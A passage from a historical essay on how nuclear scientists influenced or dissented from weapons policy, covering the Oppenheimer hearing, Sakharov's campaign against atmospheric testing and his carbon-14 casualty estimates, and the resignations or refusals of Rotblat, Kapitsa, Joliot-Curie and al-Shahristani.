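### The stated grounds and the likely motives

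On May 27 the board recommended, by two votes to one, that the AEC not restore Oppenheimer's clearance, with Evans dissenting. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. According to Jaeggli, it held three things against him: his lies, the possibility that his Communist associates could influence him, and his lack of "enthusiastic support" for the hydrogen bomb program.

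On June 29, a day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired, the commissioners voted four to one to deny it. The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954), signed by Strauss and two others, gave two grounds. One was "fundamental defects" of character, with six examples of false or contradictory statements, starting with the Chevalier story. The other was that he had continued to associate with Communists, including Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris the previous December.

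The majority also wrote that neither the commissioners nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to reconcile with the board's complaint about his lack of enthusiasm. The board may have been judging his conduct after Truman's decision, when an adviser might owe the program more help. But one of the majority's six examples was Oppenheimer's testimony about Seaborg's letter, and they pointed out that his October 1949 report had left out Seaborg's view. Even if the commissioners were judging only his honesty, they drew part of their evidence from how he had given advice.

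In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) answered the majority point by point. He thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, and 11 years of surveillance had produced no sign that he had. He called the Chevalier lies "inexcusable" but saw nothing similar in the years since. On Seaborg's letter, he asked what Oppenheimer could have gained by hiding it and then giving it to the AEC in his files. Seaborg had raised no objection when the GAC reviewed its advice in December 1949.

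Historians generally attribute the hearing to motives other than security. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the affair "pure political character assassination" and finds that nobody involved had real concerns that Oppenheimer was a spy. Strauss also had a personal grievance, because Oppenheimer had mocked his fear of exporting radioactive isotopes at a congressional session in June 1949, rating the isotopes somewhere between electronic devices and vitamins in importance.

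The timing supports a political explanation for the hearing. The government had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations since the war, and Groves had cleared him anyway. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb came later, and the people who had fought him over it reopened the question of his clearance. But the rules had also changed under an executive order of April 1953, which required agencies to suspend anyone whose employment might not be "clearly consistent" with national security. A neutral official who read Oppenheimer's file under that order might also have felt obliged to act.

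There was a real security case against Oppenheimer, and Wellerstein makes it better than Strauss did. Oppenheimer had repeatedly lied to security officers about an attempt at espionage. While he ran Los Alamos, he had an affair with Jean Tatlock, a former fiancée with Communist ties, and at the hearing he tried to argue that this was consistent with good security. Wellerstein doubts that his conduct would meet clearance standards even today, and thinks the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would probably have denied him clearance if it had followed all its own rules. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert wrote, in a statement the AEC released with the decision, that the evidence made "no other conclusion possible".

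It seems most likely that Oppenheimer's record did contain damaging material, and that his opponents used it because of the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. The government had tolerated the same record for a decade while it wanted his help. This was arguably more threatening to other advisers than an invented charge, since many people who had been politically active in the 1930s had something in their files that could be used against them.

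On December 16, 2022, the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision, cancelling its legal force. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) cited "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and said the evidence of Oppenheimer's loyalty had only grown stronger.

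Wellerstein agrees that the AEC broke its rules and thinks Strauss probably broke the law, but he argues that the order did not vindicate Oppenheimer. It did not find that he had deserved a clearance or that the charges about his character were false. To say so, the department would have had to suggest that lying to security officers is acceptable, which no agency that issues clearances could do. The order also did not rule on whether an agency may count unwelcome advice against an adviser.

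### Did the hearing silence other advisers?

*American Prometheus*, which Jaeggli quotes, makes the usual claim that Oppenheimer's case put all scientists "on notice" that challenging state policy could have serious consequences. At least one official had wanted such an effect. When Fuchs confessed in 1950, Strauss told the FBI's director that his case would make many scientists "very careful of what they say publicly". But there is little evidence that Oppenheimer's hearing had this effect, because that would require showing that advisers later withheld objections they would otherwise have made.

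The clearest example of fear comes from outside the government. In 1954 Ed Friedman, then an undergraduate at MIT, tried to organize a protest in Oppenheimer's favor. Friedman later told Wellerstein that his professors had told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble. This is one man's memory of advice he received as a student, so it is weak evidence about people who already held clearances and sat on committees.

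Staff at Los Alamos protested openly. On June 7, after the board's recommendation and before the AEC's decision, Fred Ribe, a junior physicist, wrote a petition to Eisenhower and the AEC. The petition called the board's reasoning "alarming" and warned that the defense laboratories would find it harder to recruit scientists. It had 282 signatures within a day and eventually 494, including Ribe's. More than 80 percent of the Theoretical Division signed. *Protest by U.S. Scientists* (1954), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that another group of American scientists called for a review of the whole security program, which the group said was "motivated more by the risks of politics" than by the danger of leaks.

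Strauss felt he had to respond, and wrote to Ribe that the AEC did not want "yes men" and that no government scientist should slant his advice for fear of being unpopular. When he visited the laboratory, scientists told him angrily that the hearing had caused a "very grave morale problem". Jaeggli mentions no resignations and no punishment of the signers. Ribe went on to lead a division at Los Alamos, and another signer, Harold Agnew, became the laboratory's director.

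The petition shows that hundreds of cleared scientists were willing to criticize the AEC under their own names, but not that they would have opposed a weapon. They were defending a former director whom many of them admired, their numbers protected them, and the laboratory needed them. A GAC member writing a dissent lacked the protection of numbers, and after 1954 he also knew that a hostile lawyer might read his words back to him years later. This could well have made advisers more careful about what they wrote, but nobody quoted in these accounts says it did.

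Fear also affected Oppenheimer's opponents. Ernest Lawrence was due to testify against him but stayed away, partly because he was ill. Galison and Bernstein report that Lawrence also feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters and endangering his laboratory's AEC funding. Many physicists shunned Teller after the hearing. A scientist deciding what to say in 1954 could see that testifying for either side was risky, although only Oppenheimer's side had lost a clearance.

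Most of the changes in the GAC's membership came before the hearing. Fermi, Seaborg and Hartley Rowe, one of the majority's signers, left when their terms ended in 1950, and the chemist Willard Libby, a supporter of the hydrogen bomb, took one of the seats. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left in 1952. A president who disliked the committee's advice could wait for its members' terms to run out. But Rabi, who had called the bomb evil in 1949, was the committee's chairman when he testified for Oppenheimer.

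The Korean War and the Teller-Ulam design had already led most of the hydrogen bomb's opponents to accept it by the end of 1951. After the Soviet test of August 1953, Rabi himself warned Strauss that the Soviets might be progressing faster than the Americans. If advisers raised fewer objections to the bomb after the 1954 hearing, these earlier events could also explain the change.

If the hearing did real harm, it was most likely in the debate over nuclear testing, which was going on during the same weeks. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, called Bravo, covered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. The GAC had predicted much the same international protests in 1949. Eisenhower complained in May that the world would think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he considered proposing a halt to tests. On June 23, six days before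 the AEC's decision on Oppenheimer, he reluctantly accepted the advice of Strauss, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs to continue testing.

In 1952 Oppenheimer had argued for stopping thermonuclear tests, but by June 1954 he could no longer see the relevant secrets or advise anyone who could. The hearing does not fully explain his absence from this debate, because he had lost his seat on the GAC two years earlier and his panel's proposal had failed while he still had his clearance. Strauss, the AEC's chairman, would have opposed a halt in either case. The hearing removed a possible ally for a president who was looking for a way out, but there is no evidence that Oppenheimer could have changed the result.

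## What did Sakharov change from inside the Soviet program?

Unlike the Chicago scientists of 1945, Andrei Sakharov could take his objections to nuclear testing directly to the head of his government. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader from the mid-1950s, turned him down in 1958 and 1961, and a third attempt failed in 1962. In 1963 the Soviet government agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, as Sakharov had urged, but it had several other reasons to do so.

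### A designer with access

Igor Kurchatov was the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear program from 1943 until he died in 1960. Sakharov joined the program in 1948, a year after finishing his doctorate, and from 1950 he worked at Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. This closed city, built by prisoners about 500 kilometers from Moscow, was surrounded by rows of barbed wire and appeared on no map. By 1956 the program had a second, rival weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70.

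Sakharov's first design, a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, worked when tested in August 1953. He and his colleagues then found a two-stage design similar to Teller and Ulam's, which they tested in November 1955. The Soviet Academy of Sciences made him a full member at 32, and the state named him a Hero of Socialist Labor in 1953, 1956 and 1962. He believed that war was less likely if both sides had the bomb. He declined to join the Communist Party because of its past crimes.

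Scientists at Arzamas-16 discussed politics quite freely. They could also read Western journals, including Rabinowitch's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so Sakharov knew how Szilard and others had tried to influence their governments.

Officials listened to warnings about safety. Shortly before the 1953 test, the physicist Viktor Gavrilov pointed out that fallout would reach people far outside the test site, and the authorities moved thousands of them. In 1956 officials postponed testing a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons, partly because scientists could not predict how far the blast and fallout would travel. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that the government scrapped that bomb in 1958, after the minister who had championed it died.

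Officials were less willing to hear scientists' opinions about using the weapons. The 1955 test killed a soldier and a small child. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov made a toast, hoping that no Soviet bomb would ever explode over a city. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin answered with a crude joke implying that scientists should build the bombs and let the military choose the targets.

### The warning of 1954

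Physicists senior to Sakharov had already tried to change how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war. In late March 1954, weeks after the American Bravo test, Kurchatov and three colleagues drafted an article on the danger of atomic war. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, helped write it and on April 1 sent it to Khrushchev, then head of the Communist Party, with copies to the head of government, Georgy Malenkov, and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Malyshev suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on weapons.

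Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the draft in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Kurchatov's group presented it as a reply to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan, under which the nuclear powers would share material for peaceful uses. But the group also warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible across the globe, and called for a complete ban on military uses of atomic energy. The warning conflicted with party doctrine, which held that socialism would win any future world war.

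Malenkov had said something similar in a speech on March 12, warning that a war with the United States would mean "the end of world civilization". Khrushchev and Molotov, his rivals for power, attacked the statement, and he retracted it in April. One or both of them presumably blocked the physicists' article. In January 1955 Khrushchev called Malenkov's remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", and Malenkov lost his post the next month. The government did use the physicists' arguments against Eisenhower's plan, which suited its policy, in its formal reply to Washington.

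Khrushchev soon adopted much of the view he had condemned. In 1956 a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that weapons designers, above all Kurchatov, were critical in educating the leadership. If they are right, the 1954 warning had a delayed influence.

The evidence for this is mostly timing, and some of it fits poorly. Malenkov gave his speech about two weeks before the physicists finished their draft, so Smirnov and Zubok have to suppose that he had heard their argument early. News that Bravo had forced unplanned evacuations broke the day before he spoke, and it could have alarmed him without Kurchatov's influence. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who told Eisenhower in 1955 that he favored abolishing these weapons, may also have had his own reasons, since he had supervised an exercise in which 44,000 soldiers staged a mock battle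 after a real atomic bomb was exploded.

### Counting the victims of a test

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write about the American "clean bomb", which would get nearly all its energy from fusion and so produce little of the usual fallout. Edward Teller had helped turn Eisenhower against a test ban by arguing that further tests would lead to such a bomb. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii answered that even pure fusion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This radioactive carbon enters all living things and has a half-life of about 5,700 years.

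In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) calculated how many people the carbon-14 from nuclear explosions would harm, starting with the amount produced per megaton. A one-megaton fission explosion splits about 60 kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and each split leaves about 1.5 spare neutrons, for a total of 2.25 × 10²⁶. A fusion bomb fueled with lithium and deuterium releases almost the same number for the same energy. Nearly all these neutrons end up producing carbon-14, so a clean bomb produces about as much of it as any other bomb of the same yield.

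To estimate the dose, Sakharov used natural carbon-14. Cosmic rays produce it at a known rate, and scientists had measured how often it decays in ordinary carbon, so he could calculate how many decays would follow from each new atom without tracing it through air, sea and food. One megaton would cause about 4.5 million decays in every gram of carbon in circulation, spread over roughly 8,000 years. From the amount of carbon in a body and the energy released by each decay, he calculated a total dose of 0.00075 roentgen, an older unit of radiation. This total is the sum of the doses to successive people over hundreds of generations, so no single person would receive all of it.

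Sakharov then assumed that radiation has no safe threshold and that risk is proportional to dose, so the total harm depends only on the total dose, however many people share it. About 2 percent of births involved hereditary disease, and he attributed 5 percent of those cases to the roughly 10 roentgens of natural radiation a person receives in a lifetime. This gave one case per 10,000 people for each roentgen. He tripled the figure to allow for cancer, weaker immunity and early death.

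He finally assumed an average future population of 30 billion, about ten times the population of his day:

30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgen × 0.0003 victims per roentgen ≈ 6,700 victims per megaton

Sakharov gave the result as 6,600 victims per megaton because he had rounded an earlier step. Including radioactive strontium and cesium raised the figure to about 10,000. He estimated that all tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

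The estimate has held up well, partly by luck. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2022) applied Sakharov's method to the 440 megatons that five countries exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980. The method gives 3 million victims from carbon-14, while current estimates of dose and risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov assumed about three times as many people as the United Nations projects, but he also underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancel out.

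These figures count serious illnesses, and only about half of the cancers would be fatal at recent survival rates. The figures also depend on the no-threshold assumption and on the population and medicine of the distant future. Neither Sakharov nor the United Nations committee on radiation allowed for the burning of fossil fuels, which has diluted carbon-14 with ordinary carbon. Nobody will ever be able to confirm the total by counting cases, because Sakharov's figure for carbon-14 from 50 megatons implies about 40 victims a year worldwide, far too few to notice among all other illnesses.

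Teller and Albert Latter took the opposite view in *Our Nuclear Future*, published the same year. Teller estimated that people received about a hundred times more radiation from other sources than from tests, and that tests shortened the average life by about two days. He and Sakharov could both have been right about the numbers, since a very small risk to billions of people can still produce many victims. They disagreed about whether a government may impose that risk. Sakharov rejected the comparison with car accidents, because cars make life better and the law can punish a careless driver. Nobody could prove that a test had caused a particular death, so "the crime cannot be punished".

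Sakharov's article condemned all nuclear testing, including his own country's, but it was not dissent when it appeared in June 1958, because Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet tests on March 31. Khrushchev also personally approved the publication of a popular version for foreign readers. Within months, however, he decided to resume testing, which put the article at odds with Soviet policy.

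### Calculation in place of tests

The United States and Britain had continued testing after Khrushchev's announcement, and by September 1958 he was preparing to resume Soviet tests. Sakharov wrote a plan to avoid this, under which the Soviet Union would wait at least a year, redesign the devices due for testing so that it could deploy them untested, and drop the rule that every new weapon needed a test. It would also invest in computers and in experiments that imitated parts of an explosion. The United States took a similar approach after it stopped testing in 1992.

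Sakharov took the plan to Kurchatov, the only person he thought might influence Khrushchev. Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on vacation, but Khrushchev refused. Sakharov later heard that Khrushchev had been extremely displeased and never fully trusted Kurchatov again.

The tests took place about two months later. Sakharov admitted that they were a great success and technically important, which suggests that calculation could not yet fully replace testing. His plan had no traceable effect. Both sides had stopped testing by the end of the year while they negotiated, but nothing connects this pause to his plan.

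### The 50-megaton bomb

On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume that fall. He was confronting the West over Berlin and had very few missiles that could reach the United States. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only person who openly objected. He told Khrushchev in a note that new tests would endanger the talks on a test ban, disarmament and world peace. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues, saying that he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

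Sakharov then ran the project to build the largest bomb in history, partly because he hoped that a record-breaking series of tests would be the last in the atmosphere. Viktor Adamskii and Smirnov, who worked on the bomb with him, recall in the Wilson Center bulletin that he wanted to show politicians that nobody could win a nuclear war. But he also considered putting the bomb in a giant torpedo to destroy enemy ports. He dropped the idea when a rear admiral told him that such mass killing was repugnant to sailors.

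The design could have released 100 megatons, but Sakharov replaced the uranium-238 in its final stage with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. The bomb exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on October 30 with a force of 50 megatons, 97 percent of it from fusion. Wellerstein writes that at full power it would have released about half as many fission products as all the tests before the 1958 pause.

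The clearest case of Sakharov changing how a weapons decision was carried out is the reduction of a 100-megaton bomb to 50 megatons. By his own figures, the reduction spared about 330,000 people from the effects of carbon-14 alone, but the bomb he did build would harm another 330,000. Khrushchev may have had his own reason to accept the smaller explosion, since he told a party congress that a 100-megaton test might break all the windows in the country.

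### The duplicate test

Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 had reached nearly the same bomb design by the fall of 1962, and the government planned to test both versions before choosing one. Sakharov thought the second test would kill people without teaching anyone anything. Time's *The Dissident ANDREI SAKHAROV* recounts that he telephoned Khrushchev on September 25 and told him the test was pointless. Khrushchev said he would ask about a postponement, but the bomb exploded the next day.

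sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist* says that officials had secretly moved the second test forward so that Sakharov could not stop it. If so, his objection did change the schedule, but in the wrong direction. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He later called it the most terrible lesson of his life and concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs".

In 1961 Khrushchev could claim to know more than Sakharov about Berlin and American intentions, but in 1962 he could not claim to know more about whether two bombs were nearly identical. Sakharov's failure to stop the duplicate test that year therefore suggests that better information would not have been enough. Each laboratory wanted its own design to win, and officials had little reason to cancel a test to spare victims nobody could identify.

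### How much of the 1963 treaty was his?

The American, British and Soviet governments had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. They could not agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government would not allow as many visits as the Americans demanded.

Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, as the Americans had already proposed. Tests in the air produced most of the fallout that worried him, and a ban on them did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. Sakharov wrote that he was proud of his contribution, and that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions.

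Sakharov's admirers give him a great deal of credit. The American Institute of Physics says he convinced the leadership to accept the American proposal, and according to sakharov.space, a breakthrough became possible only after he persuaded Khrushchev. Von Hippel writes more cautiously that "this time the Soviet leadership listened", citing Sakharov's memoirs.

In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Sakharov's colleague Adamskii relates that he and others at Arzamas-16 were deeply worried about fallout and tried to persuade Soviet policymakers to accept a ban on all but underground tests. This makes it more likely that the idea reached the government from the laboratory, but it also means that Sakharov should share the credit. Both men described their own efforts many years later. In Collier's terms, the claim passes a hoop test, because the scientists made their proposal before the government agreed to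 the treaty. A smoking gun would be something like Kremlin minutes in which Khrushchev gives their argument as his reason, but these accounts rely on memory.

Khrushchev also had his own reasons for agreeing to the treaty. Protests against fallout had been growing since Bravo, and in 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling and his allies had collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric tests. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) mentions the crisis but not Sakharov's suggestion in its summary of how the treaty came about. Adamskii and Smirnov think the 50-megaton explosion may have helped indirectly by frightening the world, although the talks continued for nearly two more years.

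The proposal was also much easier for Khrushchev to accept than Sakharov's earlier ones. In 1958, 1961 and 1962, Sakharov had asked him to give up tests that the military or the laboratories wanted. This one let both countries keep developing weapons through underground tests. Khrushchev had heard the argument about fallout victims before without changing his mind, so it probably did not convince him in 1963.

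Sakharov and his colleagues therefore seem likely to have helped bring about the treaty, perhaps by reminding their government of an American offer when it was looking for an agreement. The treaty could well have happened without them. They may have helped reverse a government decision, but the evidence is much weaker than for the scientists' part in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

Even a small share of the credit for the treaty would matter by Sakharov's measure. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, or about 132 a year. At his estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton, each year of testing at that pace would harm about 1.3 million people. Both countries had stopped testing in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, so the treaty saved lives only if they would otherwise have resumed, as they had after the previous pause.

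The treaty did little to slow the arms race. According to the National Security Archive, it made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, adding about 31 megatons.

### From a secret letter to a public essay

Sakharov stayed in the weapons program after 1963, although it no longer really needed him, because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. Pyotr Kapitsa, another leading physicist, had left the bomb project after a few months in 1945. Sakharov's years in the program gave him more chances to be heard.

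In July 1967, Sakharov wrote to the Soviet government by secret mail, urging it to accept an American proposal that both countries hold off on building defenses against ballistic missiles. He thought a race to build such defenses would make nuclear war much more likely. He attached two technical appendices and a ten-page article, and asked permission to publish the article in a Soviet newspaper to help American scientists "curb their hawks", but the government refused.

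Five years later the two countries did sign a treaty limiting missile defenses, but there is no sign that Sakharov's letter contributed to it. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) attributes the change in Soviet thinking partly to informal meetings between American and Soviet scientists. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy who helped organize the meetings, also credited them.

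In early 1968 Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. It covered the dangers of nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and called for free debate and cooperation between East and West. He did not hide it. A secretary at Arzamas-16 typed the manuscript, and a carbon copy went to the KGB, the Soviet secret police. Sakharov then let it circulate among readers who copied banned texts by hand or typewriter. The *New York Times* published it in July, and more than 18 million copies appeared worldwide within about a year.

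The authorities declared him politically unreliable that month and removed him from secret work, according to sakharov.space. They did not formally dismiss him from the bomb project until 1969. The state had tolerated his objections to weapons policy for ten years while he kept them inside the program. It gave him his third Hero of Socialist Labor award in 1962, the year after Khrushchev's rebuke, and Khrushchev called him "a moral crystal among scientists". His earlier punishment, a pay cut and the loss of an administrative post, came after he wrote to the government in support of political dissidents. Oppenheimer, by contrast, lost his clearance partly because of advice he had given in secret.

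Sakharov's later punishment was much harsher than Oppenheimer's. In 1980, after he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in an interview, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. He went on prolonged hunger strikes there, and the authorities repeatedly force-fed him. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, let him return to Moscow after nearly seven years in exile.

Within months, Sakharov was arguing about missile defense again. Gorbachev was refusing to cut nuclear weapons unless President Ronald Reagan accepted limits on his "Star Wars" program to shoot down missiles. In February 1987 Sakharov, who had been out of the weapons program for almost twenty years, told an international forum in Moscow that Star Wars would never work well enough to matter and that the Soviet Union should agree to cuts without those limits. Two weeks later the leadership separated medium-range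 missiles in Europe from the other issues, and a treaty that year eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Von Hippel, who presented Sakharov's recommendation to Gorbachev at the Kremlin, notes that Gorbachev's close adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged the same change in a memo the day before the decision.

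## What followed when scientists refused, resigned or told the public?

Sakharov designed bombs for years while objecting to how his government tested them, until it removed him from secret work in 1968. Other scientists refused the work, left it, or told outsiders about it. The consequences for the four who refused or left ranged from losing a box of papers to eleven years in prison, and none of them stopped a program. Disclosure sometimes achieved more because it gave other governments information they could act on.

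### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with his British mentor, James Chadwick. He believed the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. That March, as Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, Groves said over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat remembered feeling that this betrayed an ally that was losing thousands of people every day. He wrote his account four decades later and did not vouch for Groves's exact words.

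Rotblat stayed for several more months. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his explanation that the Germans might still have found a shortcut. Toward the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to go home.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded by showing Chadwick a thick file of spying allegations against Rotblat, who was supposedly planning to return to England, then fly out and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations, which were easy to disprove because they had given them dates. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.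 Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train on the way, and he never recovered it.

The Trinity test took place less than seven months after Rotblat left, and nothing suggests that his absence delayed it. Because he had been ordered to keep quiet, his departure also did not make colleagues wonder whether they should leave too. Many of them had joined because of Germany. When Rotblat asked why they had stayed, the most common answer was that they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some preferred to wait until the war with Japan was over, and others feared for their careers. In his view, most scientists at the time had no moral scruples about the work.

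In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. He is certainly the only well-known one, but security officers made him hide his reason for leaving, and they could have done the same to others.

Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from different countries discussed nuclear dangers. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His later influence came more from thirty or forty years of organizing than from his resignation.

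### Kapitsa asks for more power

Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project a year after Rotblat left the American one, and many people abroad believed he had refused to build the weapon. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated that story from the *New York Times*, which had heard it from American scientists returning from the Soviet Union. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, used Kapitsa's letters to show that the story was wrong.

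In August 1945 the Soviet government put its atomic bomb project under a Special Committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. Kapitsa and Kurchatov were the only scientists among its nine members. On October 3 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists. He thought scientists should one day have the standing that church patriarchs once had beside the emperor. He asked Stalin to release him from the committee.

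Stalin did not answer, so Kapitsa wrote again on November 25. He wanted the project to concentrate on one route to the bomb under one leader, and to require a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa wrote that he felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way". Kozhevnikov concludes that the threat to resign was probably rhetorical and that Kapitsa hoped to get more control. The letters support this reading, since in them Kapitsa discusses how to build the bomb faster and more cheaply and never questions whether to build it.

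Stalin released Kapitsa from the project in December 1945. According to Kurchatov's notes from a meeting with Stalin the following January, someone questioned whether Kapitsa and other physicists were working for the good of the country. Stalin promised the project support on "a Russian scale", without concern for cost. Kurchatov kept pursuing several routes at once, which Kapitsa had considered a waste. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949, three years and eight months after Kapitsa left. The project did not depend on him, though his plan might have been quicker or slower.

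Kapitsa lost his seat on the committee, and in August 1946 the government also dismissed him as director of his institute and as head of the oxygen industry, officially because of faults in the oxygen equipment he had invented. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was probably behind it, but has only circumstantial evidence. Kapitsa continued with small experiments at his country house. He wrote to the new leaders soon after Beria's arrest in July 1953, and in 1955 he became director of the institute again.

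### Joliot-Curie announces his refusal

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1935, was the scientific head of France's Atomic Energy Commission. His team started the country's first reactor, Zoé, in December 1948. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he insisted that France would never develop nuclear weapons. He had joined the Communist Party during the war, when Communists formed much of the French Resistance.

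On April 5, 1950, he told a party congress that communist scientists would not give "a jot of their science" to a war against the Soviet Union. According to the American Institute of Physics, he told friends that month that he could not imagine what else the government would need to dismiss him. The government dismissed him on April 28. Time reported that Premier Georges Bidault cited the scientist's public statements and acceptance of the party's resolutions.

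Joliot-Curie was probably dismissed for other reasons too. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) describes a growing French lobby for nuclear weapons, and cites a historian's guess that officials feared losing American aid if he stayed. Joliot-Curie had presented his refusal as loyalty to one side in the Cold War, which made it easy for Bidault to remove him as a Communist without answering his objection to the bomb.

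Colleagues who had sought Frédéric Joliot-Curie out at conferences now avoided him. His wife, the chemist Irène Joliot-Curie, lost her own post on the commission a few months later. He still had some influence outside government. After the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a broadcast in 1954, Joliot-Curie wrote to him suggesting that scientists issue a joint warning about nuclear weapons. His suggestion led to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955.

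The French government had not yet decided to build a bomb when it dismissed Joliot-Curie, so there was no weapons schedule for his departure to delay. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Nuclear Museum's *Postwar France* explains that the peaceful reactor program led to the French bomb. Joliot-Curie had started that program and directed its early staff, although later reactors used a different design from Zoé, the first French reactor. The state kept the laboratories he had built, so he could withhold only his own work from a weapon.

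### Al-Shahristani says no in prison

The Iraqi nuclear scientist Hussain al-Shahristani suffered the most of the four. CNN (2003) described him as imprisoned for refusing to join Saddam Hussein's weapons program in 1979. *The Achilles Trap* (Coll, 2024) gives a different order of events.

The secret police arrested al-Shahristani on December 4, 1979, because of his contacts with Dawa, an underground Shiite party. They tortured him for 22 days, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. About seven months after the arrest, guards moved him to a comfortable house in Baghdad. Saddam's half brother Barzan al-Tikriti, who ran the intelligence service, visited him there and asked for his help with a nuclear weapon. Al-Shahristani answered that this "may not be a service to my country". He thought Saddam would use any such weapon on Iraqis first. The Philippine Star's *Iraqi dissident Saddam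 has no nukes but* (2003) dates the request to September 1980, a little later than Coll does. Both accounts put it after the arrest.

He may have objected earlier too. He told the reporter Robert Fisk that Saddam had come to the atomic energy offices in 1979 and ordered work on weapons, and that he had protested that this would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Fisk, 1997, *Iraq's chamber of horrors*). This is hard to reconcile with *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which finds that Iraq had no covert weapons program until after June 1981, though Saddam could have raised the idea without starting a program. Either way, the police seem to have arrested al-Shahristani for his religious politics. When he later refused, he gave up a way out of prison. He went back to Abu Ghraib and escaped during the air raids of February 1991.

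His friend Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist, had written to Saddam twice asking for his release. The intelligence service arrested Jafar in January 1980. In June, while Jafar was still in custody, Barzan asked him for a bomb as well, and he decided to cooperate. His guards brought him books, and he started with one on separating uranium-235. He became the intellectual leader of Iraq's bomb program.

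The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* says the two arrests made Iraq's already dysfunctional nuclear program worse. The program was in a state of "drift" when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. The war with Iran had also drained its resources, so the arrests explain only part of the trouble. Al-Shahristani's refusal itself probably explains less, because his specialties had little to do with bombs. After the raid, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was within a few years of a weapon.

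### When could a program continue without the person who left?

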